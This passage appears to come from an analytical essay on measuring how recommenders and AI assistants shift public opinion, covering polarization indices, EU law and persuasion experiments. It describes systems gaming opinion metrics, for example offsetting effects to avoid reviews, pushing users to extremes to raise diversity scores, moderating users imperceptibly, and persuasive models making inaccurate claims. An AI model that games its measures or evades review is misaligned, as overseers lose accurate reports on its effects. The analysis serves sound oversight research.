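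These numbers are invented, and a real system might find offsetting harder than earning reward some other way. Still, offsetting resembles what the robot did when it put a vase back on the conveyor belt to restore the baseline. If the measure only triggers a review and isn't part of the reward, the system has no reason to offset. But a company that wanted to avoid reviews could tune the system to do it, and only re-interviewing the same people would reveal that.

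### Measuring everyone's opinions

Any penalty on opinion needs data on people's opinions, and political opinions are especially sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts them in a special category of data that companies may not process without an exception such as explicit consent. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves that rule in place.

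Data on individual people's opinions is hard to anonymize. Before Costello and colleagues published the corrected dataset from their study of about 2,000 volunteers, they removed names, IP addresses, locations, detailed timestamps and everything participants had written in their own words. They still describe the files as deidentified rather than anonymous, because an unusual combination of answers might identify someone. A platform that stored an estimate of each user's position on dozens of issues would hold records that identify dissidents, which a government could demand or a hacker could steal.

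The objection applies less to measuring a population than to training on it. An experiment with 20,000 people in each group was enough to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and on a platform with 100 million users, that is 0.04 percent of them, who could all be volunteers. Researchers can protect even those people with randomized response. Each person privately flips a coin and answers a yes-or-no question truthfully on heads, and on tails gives an answer chosen at random. No single answer reveals much, but the share of "yes" answers is

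0.25 + 0.5p

where p is the true share, so the researchers can work backward to p. The price is precision. A two-point shift in p, which is four standard errors with direct answers from 20,000 people in each group, is only two standard errors with the coin, and the study needs four times as many people to make up for it.

None of that works for a training signal. To penalize a system for each recommendation, designers need to know each user's current opinion and which way the recommendation will push it. A per-user penalty has the same requirement. Privacy is therefore a reason to prefer occasional reviews based on samples, or output audits like that of Cen and colleagues, which runs on a platform's algorithm without access to users' private data.

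### What European law requires

The European Union has rules at both the population and individual levels, and none of them sets a target for public opinion. The Digital Services Act applies at the population level. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to investigate and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and to undergo independent audits. The Act defines no baseline for public opinion and no measure of distance from one, so it resembles a review trigger without a numerical threshold.

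The AI Act's rule on manipulation, Article 5, is closer to the individual level. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort the behavior of a person or group. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In practice this is like a per-user penalty with a very large tolerance. A feed that used deception to frighten one voter into switching sides might violate it, but a one-point drift across a whole electorate almost certainly wouldn't, because nobody's judgment would be appreciably impaired.

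| Provision | What it covers | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms' effects on civic discourse and elections | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks from the largest general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public | Yes, since August 2026 |
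| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Systems intended to influence votes | No, from 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which reflects amendments adopted in 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendments also added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026, but those concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

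Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act clearly covers an AI feature that gradually tilts public opinion. They think it unclear whether a judge would treat biased editing of users' posts as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, since a slanted text need not be false or misleading and nobody has yet shown that such slants change votes. They also doubt that the slant is serious enough to count as a systemic risk from a large model under the AI Act. That Act's disclosure rule mostly doesn't apply either, because it covers only text published to inform the public and exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date, but their main points don't depend on the timing.

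The provision on influencing votes looks more promising, but it covers only systems *intended* for that use. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider puts in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A product that its provider describes as a writing aid is therefore outside the provision, however many votes it shifts. Tsirtsis and colleagues concede that the AI Act might apply if a causal effect on voting were proven.

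That proof would have to come from the kind of measurement that critics of population penalties distrust, most likely a randomized experiment on a platform's own users. Outsiders may struggle to run one. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a commitment to help create and fund an independent body to give researchers access to data.

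## Which property of public opinion should count

Penalizing a shift in public opinion, or setting a threshold that triggers a review, requires reducing public opinion to a number. Researchers have proposed several measures, and the same change in opinion can raise some of them and lower others.

Suppose 100 people place themselves on a scale from −2 (admit far fewer immigrants) to 2 (admit far more), with 20 people at each of the five positions. A few years later, 50 of them are at −1 and 50 are at 1. Some people would call this public calmer because nobody holds an extreme view any more, and others would say it has split in two because nobody is left in the middle.

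### Five measures of one change

The shift in the mean is the average opinion now minus the average opinion at the baseline. Here both averages are zero, so the shift is zero. It would also be zero if half the public had moved to each end of the scale.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = Σ p(x)·(x − mean)²

where p(x) is the share of people at position x. It falls from 2 to 1, so a penalty on variance would reward whatever caused the change. Because of the square, someone at 2 adds four times as much as someone at 1, and the loss of 40 people at the extremes outweighs the loss of 20 in the middle. Variance ignores whether people have gathered into groups. Two camps at −1.41 and 1.41 would have the same variance as the original even spread.

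The Wasserstein distance between the old distribution and the new one is 0.6, because at least 60 people had to move one step each. Any change in the distribution makes the distance greater than zero, but it doesn't show what kind of change occurred. The distance would also be 0.6 if everyone had drifted 0.6 of a step toward admitting more immigrants.

Entropy measures how evenly people are distributed over the available positions:

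H = −Σ p(x)·ln p(x)

The exponential of entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of positions, or how many equally popular positions would give the same entropy. In the example it falls from 5 to 2, a large loss of variety, while variance shows an improvement. Entropy ignores distance, so two camps at −2 and 2 would also count as two positions. It also depends on how the survey divides the scale. If the pollster had offered only "fewer", "same" and "more", the effective number would have fallen from 2.9 to 2.

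The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that takes account of both groups and distance. In their model, people feel alienated from others in proportion to the distance between them, and the alienation counts for more when many people share it. The index is

P = Σ p(x)^(1+α) · p(y) · |x − y|, summed over all pairs of positions x and y

where the exponent α sets how much the size of a person's own group matters. Take α = 1. In the even spread, every share is 0.2, so each pair of positions contributes 0.2³ = 0.008 times the distance between them. The distances add up to 40, counting each pair in both directions, which gives 0.32. With two camps, each direction contributes 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25, and the total is 0.50.

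The last column of the table adds a third possibility, in which everyone ends up at 0.

| Measure | Even spread | Two camps at −1 and 1 | Everyone at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance from the even spread | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Effective number of positions | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Esteban-Ray index (α = 1) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |

The Esteban-Ray result depends on the exponent. At α = 0, the index gives group size no extra weight and equals the average distance between two randomly chosen people, which falls from 1.6 to 1.0. The two publics score as equally polarized when α is about 0.51. Esteban and Ray's conditions allow exponents up to about 1.6, so a company could defend reporting either a rise or a fall in polarization from the same data. It would have to choose the exponent before looking at the results.

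Polarization and spread also differ in real data. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, compared 21 countries and found that their rankings by polarization and by inequality often differed. The formula for polarization isn't settled either. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) points out that the 1994 result assumes individuals can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces. Without that assumption, the original conditions allow a broader family of indices, which avoid some counter-intuitive rankings.

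### Feelings toward the other side

None of these measures shows whether the two camps dislike each other. Affective polarization does, usually as the average gap between the 0-to-100 ratings that people give each party's supporters:

affective polarization = average of (rating of own side − rating of other side)

It ignores positions on issues, so the two camps in the example could be on friendly terms, and two parties with nearly identical programs could loathe each other. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a version of this measure, so its results can't be compared directly with a change in variance or in the number of positions.

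A gap can also shrink for unwelcome reasons. If people rate their own side 70 and the other side 30, and their rating of their own side then drops to 60, the gap falls from 40 to 30 although nobody thinks better of their opponents. The average gap leaves out people who belong to neither side, so it rises when lukewarm supporters stop identifying with a party, even if nobody's feelings change. Reporting the two ratings separately, along with the share of people who answered, avoids most of this confusion.

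### A target or a limit on change

Designers can use most of these numbers in two ways. A target penalizes the number itself, so the system gains by pushing it down:

penalty = λ·P(now)

A penalty on departure compares the number with its baseline and charges for a change in either direction:

penalty = λ·|P(now) − P(baseline)|

Suppose the public is already split into two camps at −1 and 1, and a recommender moves each camp halfway to the middle. The Esteban-Ray index of polarization falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The system gains 0.25λ if its objective targets low polarization, but loses 0.25λ if its objective penalizes any departure from the starting level.

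Engineers who design recommenders to reduce polarization mostly steer toward a target. They consider today's polarization harmful, and some think feeds helped cause it, in which case there is little sense in preserving it. Researchers who work on side effects, such as Krakovna and colleagues, instead penalize departure from a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues do the same for preferences. Critics of steering public opinion have more reason to object to a target than to a baseline.

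A one-sided penalty is a possible compromise. It charges only when polarization rises above the baseline:

penalty = λ·max(0, P(now) − P(baseline))

This rule penalizes the system for driving people apart but doesn't reward it for pushing them together. On its own, it would let a system narrow opinion without penalty, so the designer would need to add a second penalty for any fall in the effective number of positions. Both penalties apply to the two camps in the example, but only the second applies if everyone ends up at 0. This approach seems easier to defend than a target because nobody has to say how polarized or varied the public ought to be. The recommender designs described below don't use it.

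### Recommenders with a polarization term

The reason for adding a polarization term comes from models in which clicks and extreme opinions reinforce each other. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modeled one user and a news service that shows articles with a position of either +1 or −1. The user's opinion follows the same kind of rule as in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, and the chance of a click is

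½ + ½·(opinion)·(article's position)

Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0.2, and each new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion (0.1), their current opinion (0.5) and the article they see (0.4). If the service shows only +1 articles, the user's opinion settles at 0.84 and their click rate rises from 60 to 92 percent. If one article in ten comes from the other side, the opinion settles around 0.68 and the click rate is 77 percent. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the service's success is tied to its effect on opinion, and that adding randomness reduces both.

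*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* has a similar example with two groups of users, one starting below 0.5 and the other above it on a scale from 0 to 1. A feed that matches their leanings drives them to 0 and 1. To counter this, the recommender draws some items evenly from the whole scale. If it draws a fifth of the items this way, the average item shown to the upper group is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the groups settle near 0.1 and 0.9 as long as nobody crosses the midpoint. The variance between the groups falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but there are still two camps.

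The design in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* puts the penalty into the objective. The recommender minimizes

−(expected clicks) + γ·Σ s(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is user i's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1 and γ is the weight on polarization. The function s is zero for opinions between −0.5 and 0.5, and beyond that it is the square of the distance to the nearer edge of the band.

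The recommender can't measure opinions directly, so a neural network infers them from clicks. The recommender also estimates who influences whom, because content shown to one person can affect that person's friends. It does this by slightly varying the slant of its recommendations and updating the estimate based on how the inferred opinions respond. The estimate matters because varied feeds may do little for people who talk mainly to like-minded friends.

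The simulation had 15 users, eight who clicked most on extreme content that agreed with them and seven who clicked most on content close to their own position. Averaged over 50 runs, the recommender had about 9.3 percent lower polarization cost and about 1.3 percent higher engagement than a version that ignored the network. Raising γ reduced polarization with little loss of clicks, but the researchers attribute this to the seven users who didn't need extreme content and expect a larger loss if everyone did. Training the neural network also required more than clicks. For 500 rounds, the system showed users content of a fixed, random slant and then asked for their opinions, which a platform could do with volunteers.

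The polarization penalty in this design measures extremeness, not polarization in Esteban and Ray's sense. If the scale in the immigration example is halved to run from −1 to 1, the two camps are at −0.5 and 0.5, just inside the band with no penalty. As the public splits, the polarization penalty falls from 0.1 per person to zero, while the Esteban-Ray index rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) proposed an objective that combines a polarization target with a penalty on departure from each user's baseline. They chose weights that keep opinions stable and built the recommender. They then simulated 20 users in four communities with opinions on three connected topics. One version of the recommender used everyone's opinions to choose each recommendation, and two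 others used only those of certain groups. By design, all three led users to the same final opinions, though by different paths.

The paper shows how the costs change as the weight on polarization rises, but the final opinions are easier to understand for one isolated user and one topic. Call the user's opinion without the recommender b. In the model, to hold the user at a different opinion x, the recommender has to keep showing content with slant

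u = x + a·(x − b)

where a is the strength of the user's attachment to their own beliefs, 0.3 for one of the groups. With the weights from the simulation (1 for departure, 0.4 for polarization, 1.5 for strong recommendations, 0.8 for content far from the user's view and 0.6 for engagement), the total cost is lowest at x = 0.49b. A user who would have been at 0.65 ends up at about 0.32. If every user were isolated like this one, the spread of opinion would fall by half.

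Most of that narrowing comes from the penalty on strong recommendations, which is lowest when the content is neutral. Without the polarization term, the user would still settle at 0.55b, and raising that term's weight to 2 would bring the user down to 0.32b. A company could therefore delete the term called "polarization" from its objective and still have a recommender that pulls everyone toward the middle. Because the names of the terms can be misleading, the effect of an objective on public opinion has to be calculated. That calculation is only as good as the model, which assumes that the recommender knows every user's opinion and the whole social network.

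### How a system can satisfy an index

Optimizing an index tends to change the things it doesn't measure, and the easiest way to get a low score may not be the one the designer intended.

A polarization target can be met by making everyone agree. Variance and the Esteban-Ray index are both zero when everyone is at 0, and also when everyone is at 2. Both also fall when one side grows at the other's expense. If a recommender starts with two equal camps at −1 and 1 and converts people until the split is 90 to 10, the Esteban-Ray index drops from 0.50 to 0.18 and variance from 1 to 0.36, though nobody has become more moderate. A penalty on the shift in the mean would apply here, since the mean has moved by 0.8.

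Diversity terms fail in the opposite direction, because they give the most reward for moving people to the rarest views. Suppose 60 percent of the public is at 0, 18 percent at each of −1 and 1, and 2 percent at each extreme. The effective number of positions is 2.9. Moving 10 percent of the public from the center to −1 and 1, half to each, raises it to 3.3. Moving the same people to the extremes raises it to 3.8, so a system rewarded for variety does better with the second shift. That shift raises the Esteban-Ray index only from 0.23 to 0.25, because small groups count for little when α is 1, but it raises variance from 0.52 to 0.92.

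Rules about content can also promote fringe views. If a recommender draws its diverse items evenly from the five positions, each extreme gets a fifth of them, ten times its share of the public. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* suggests a better method, which guarantees each viewpoint a minimum share of the list but lets the recommender choose items that suit the user in other respects. This makes the varied items more relevant, but somebody still has to decide which viewpoints get a minimum and how large it is.

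Some failures involve timing. Mariano and Frasca give an example in which the objective rewards engagement too heavily and the user's own beliefs are neutral, although their current opinion, x₀, isn't. If the recommender lets that opinion fade toward neutral at rate ε, the total cost is

(−1 + ε/2)·x₀²

The cost should be low, so a slower fade always scores better than a faster one. With x₀ = 1, a fade rate of 0.1 gives a cost of −0.95 and a rate of 0.01 gives −0.995. But if the opinion never fades, the cost is 0, which is worse than either. No plan is optimal, because the recommender can always lower its cost by moderating opinion a little more slowly. A system trained on such an objective might learn to moderate its users so slowly that they would never notice.

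When software infers people's opinions, the system can also exploit errors in the inference. A recommender that uses clicks to score its own effect on opinion could, in principle, lower the score by changing what people click on without changing their views. Surveys not used in training would guard against this. These surveys could also track several of the measures at once, since a way of lowering one usually shows up in another.

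### Culture has no single scale

Every measure so far except affective polarization describes where people stand on one question. Cultural diversity covers what people value, cook, write and listen to, which can't be placed on a single scale. The effective number of positions still works because it needs only categories, but the result depends on whose diversity the researcher measures.

Imagine two countries with equal populations and two styles of music, A and B. In the first country, 90 percent of people prefer A, and in the second, 90 percent prefer B. Then both countries adopt the same streaming service, and each ends up evenly split between the two styles.

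| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of styles in both countries together | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of styles within each country | 1.4 | 2 |
| Ratio (how distinct the countries are) | 1.4 | 1 |

The two countries combined are exactly as diverse as before, but each is now more diverse internally and the difference between them has disappeared. Ecologists similarly separate the diversity of species within habitats from the diversity across them. An index computed on the whole population would stay the same, while an index computed country by country would count this as an improvement. No formula can determine whether the change is a loss, because that depends on whether people value a wide choice or a culture of their own.

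Surveys measure part of culture by asking the same questions everywhere. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers can compare the distribution of answers to each question and average the differences, or reduce the answers to a few dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used two, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Their measure misses changes in any other direction. Surveys also cover only what their designers thought to ask about, which seldom includes people's humor or prose style.

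Text offers more detail. Researchers can use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then take the average distance between pairs. Like variance, this average can be the same for very different sets. Suppose half of a large set of essays are near-copies of one essay and half are near-copies of another, at a distance of 1. The average distance is about 0.5, the same as in a set of hundreds of different essays that are each 0.5 away from every other. Sorting the texts into clusters and computing the effective number of clusters would distinguish the two sets, but the result would depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries.

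Embeddings also mix style with content. If an assistant corrects everyone's grammar and smooths their phrasing, the embeddings of their texts may move closer together while the opinions in them stay the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues avoided this by scoring only each text's stance on a named topic, which brings back a single scale.

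## How far AI systems move opinion, and whether in one direction

The choice of how to measure public opinion matters only if AI systems shift opinion enough to measure. Penalizing common drift also makes sense only if people shift in the same direction. The evidence on both points is mixed. An experiment on X found that a feed algorithm moved its users to the right, while experiments on Facebook and Instagram found almost no effect on political attitudes. Assistants have changed people's minds much more, but in conversations that researchers paid people to have, and most of the change disappeared within a year.

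### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, turning the algorithm on for some chronological feed users and off for some algorithmic feed users.

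When people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, an index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), more than twice the drift in the earlier tied-vote example. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Affective polarization and party identification didn't change. Turning the algorithm off shifted the policy index by only 0.02, which chance could easily explain.

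The estimate of 0.12 rests on the roughly 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed. Party identification held steady, so the estimate doesn't translate directly into votes. When the researchers split the sample by party, Democrats hardly moved, and Republicans and Independents accounted for nearly all of the effect, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the split is real, X's algorithm moved Republicans and Independents to the right and left Democrats about where they were, which shifts the mean and also widens the gap between Democrats and the other two groups.

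### Why turning the algorithm off changed nothing

The researchers attribute this to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Posts from political activists made up 27.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The difference for liberal posts was smaller, at 33.0 percent compared with 32.0. People new to the algorithmic feed began following some of the accounts it showed them. By the end of the study, 11.7 percent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

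X's chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, so these choices outlast the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that the two groups saw or would have seen. The feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60 percent. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to, and goes on reading them. (This also makes such a person a poor baseline for what people would think without the algorithm.)

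The explanation has gaps. People who had been using the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The data on what appeared in people's feeds at the end came from only 599 participants, who had installed a browser extension. The direction of the shift is also specific to X in the summer of 2023, and a platform with another owner, or X after an update, might move opinion the other way or not at all.

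### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The experiments that found no effect come from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American presidential election. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, much like the half of the X study that turned the algorithm off. People saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and their polarization, on issues or in feelings, didn't change significantly. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs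 (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news but their attitudes stayed the same.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers polarize people. In a sample of 23,377 users, they lowered the ranking of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the treatment group's feeds for three months. Such posts made up 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

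Removing whole categories of content had no greater effect. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the election. It found no detectable effects. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), the newest paper from the project, researchers cut about 70 percent of posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation and found no measurable effects on attitudes.

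The strongest intervention was to leave the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random 27 percent to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. Deactivation had close to zero effect on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy. Leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, but the estimate fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

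### What the null results rule out

Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is a demanding test of the claim that echo chambers transform individuals, but the experiment could have missed the drift of 0.05 from the voting example. It also wasn't designed to detect a shared drift in one direction. If showing people less from their own side has any effect, it should pull liberals and conservatives in opposite directions, and most of the eight measures concerned extremity or partisan hostility.

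These results also don't contradict the X experiment, because most of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same, they too found no effect.

Critics have questioned whether the control groups saw normal feeds. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and that the chronological-feed study didn't account for this. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu counts 63 such emergency measures and cites an estimate that they reduced untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent. The experiment on untrustworthy sources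 therefore tested a further reduction in feeds that already had less untrustworthy content than usual. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and only for volunteers.

Rizoiu still calls the study good science. His objections are reasons to think the Meta experiments could have missed an effect, but they don't show that one existed.

### The argument that media effects are minimal

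Many communication researchers would have predicted these null results, because a long tradition in their field holds that media have "minimal effects" on people's beliefs. People choose sources they already agree with, pay little attention to politics and hold views formed over decades of family, work and friendship, so a few weeks of different posts shouldn't matter much. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* places itself in this tradition. It notes that political misinformation makes up a tiny part of social media and that Americans seldom share it. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

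If AI systems move opinion as little as other media do, a penalty on opinion change would restrict them to prevent something that barely happens. But Vargiu and Nai add that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races, which is the aggregation argument again. The advertising figure also describes a contest in which both sides advertise. In the Facebook and Instagram study, most presidential advertisements targeted the party's own supporters, whose opinions had little room to shift. A feed's ranking algorithm, by contrast, reaches all the feed's users and has no competing algorithm within that feed.

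### Conversations with an assistant

The case for minimal effects is harder to maintain for assistants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

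The average model and prompt moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Single written messages also move people, but less. A conversation with one version of GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another large study in which a single message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 points.

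Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims. Telling a model to use information raised its effect by 27 percent over a plain instruction to be persuasive, whereas adapting arguments to the individual added less than half a point. This matters for the choice of penalty because, if the same facts work on nearly everyone, a persuasive assistant doesn't need to find each person's vulnerabilities, and it is more likely to move people in the same direction than to influence each person differently. Raters judged about 19 percent of the claims inaccurate, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

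Changing opinions of candidates in a real election is a harder test than changing opinions of policy statements. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) ran such tests, and Waldron (2026) reports the results on a 100-point scale in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

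*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for immigration moved a binary measure of opinion by 0.20, compared with 0.14 for a video of a human making the case. The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the difference may come from the chatbot's different format and extra time.

### Against expert persuaders

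Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders several advantages. Their 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Participants talked by text with either a human or one of several recent models, and the researchers didn't tell them which.

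| Persuader | Immediate effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human speed and length | 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The coaching, which let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, didn't make a statistically significant difference, but slowing the AI down did. When the AI had to write replies of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

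These results suggest another possible limit on outputs, a cap on how much an assistant writes when it argues about politics. The cap would also make the assistant less informative, including when it debunks conspiracy theories.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an experiment on charitable giving, the AI had raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers had, but after four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

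Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the election experiments about a third remained after more than a month. The roughly 15 percent left after ten months suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts, since a constant loss of 60 percent a month would have left almost nothing. However, these figures come from different models and different participants. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were an exception, with no significant decline in their effect over two months.

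A remaining shift of 1.9 points is small for one person but not for public opinion, provided enough people have the conversation and the models push the same way. Repeated conversations might also matter. If their lasting effects added up, seven conversations on one issue would leave a shift of about 13 points, as much as one conversation achieves on the day. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Each further conversation could just as well add less, since someone who has heard an argument six times may have little left to learn from it.

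### From a paid conversation to public opinion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay. How much AI systems change public opinion depends on what people do on their own, and there is less evidence about that.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. In it, 32 percent of chatbot users had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote, which the institute equates to 13 percent of all eligible voters. This implies that about 41 percent of voters used chatbots at all. These shares have probably risen since.

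Most of those people wanted information or help with a task, not an argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified political conversations with assistants and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of what users asked for. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would keep up long, demanding political discussions outside a survey. This limits deliberate persuasion but does less to protect people from a political tilt in ordinary help. The sentence completions from the biased writing assistant described earlier shifted people's opinions by the equivalent of nearly 12 points out of 100.

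The induced shift also depends on what the assistant replaces. If someone would otherwise have read a search result that moved them by 2 points, and a chatbot moves them by 3, the chatbot has induced a shift of 1. The UK AI Security Institute tested this by randomly assigning 2,858 people to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines before and after. Both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount, even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive.

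Researchers ran these trials in one country, with a few models and short sessions. They measured whether people believed particular claims, not which policies they favored, and two sources can teach the same facts but favor different policies. Still, counting the full effect of a chatbot conversation as an induced shift will usually overestimate the shift, because most people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have learned something from another source.

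### Whether assistants push the same way

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers decided which side the models argued for. Waldron notes that Lin and colleagues randomized the direction so that their work wouldn't shift opinion overall. These studies measure how far an assistant can move opinion, but finding out which way assistants move it without instructions requires looking at their ordinary output. The best evidence on this is the similar slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in writing edits by different companies' assistants, which may or may not produce a shared drift in opinion.

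Some factors work against a drift in one direction. X's feed favors conservative posts, whereas the models' edits leaned toward gun control, so someone who uses both may get pushes that partly cancel. Persuasive models are also becoming cheap, so rival campaigns could each run their own. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small open model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

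But equal access wouldn't guarantee a balanced result. Suppose half the voters support Harris and half support Trump, and everyone talks only with the chatbot for the other candidate. If the effects matched the American ones, Trump supporters would move 3.9 points toward Harris and Harris supporters 1.5 points toward Trump. Average opinion would then move about 1.2 points toward Harris, and the gap between the two camps would narrow by 5.4 points.

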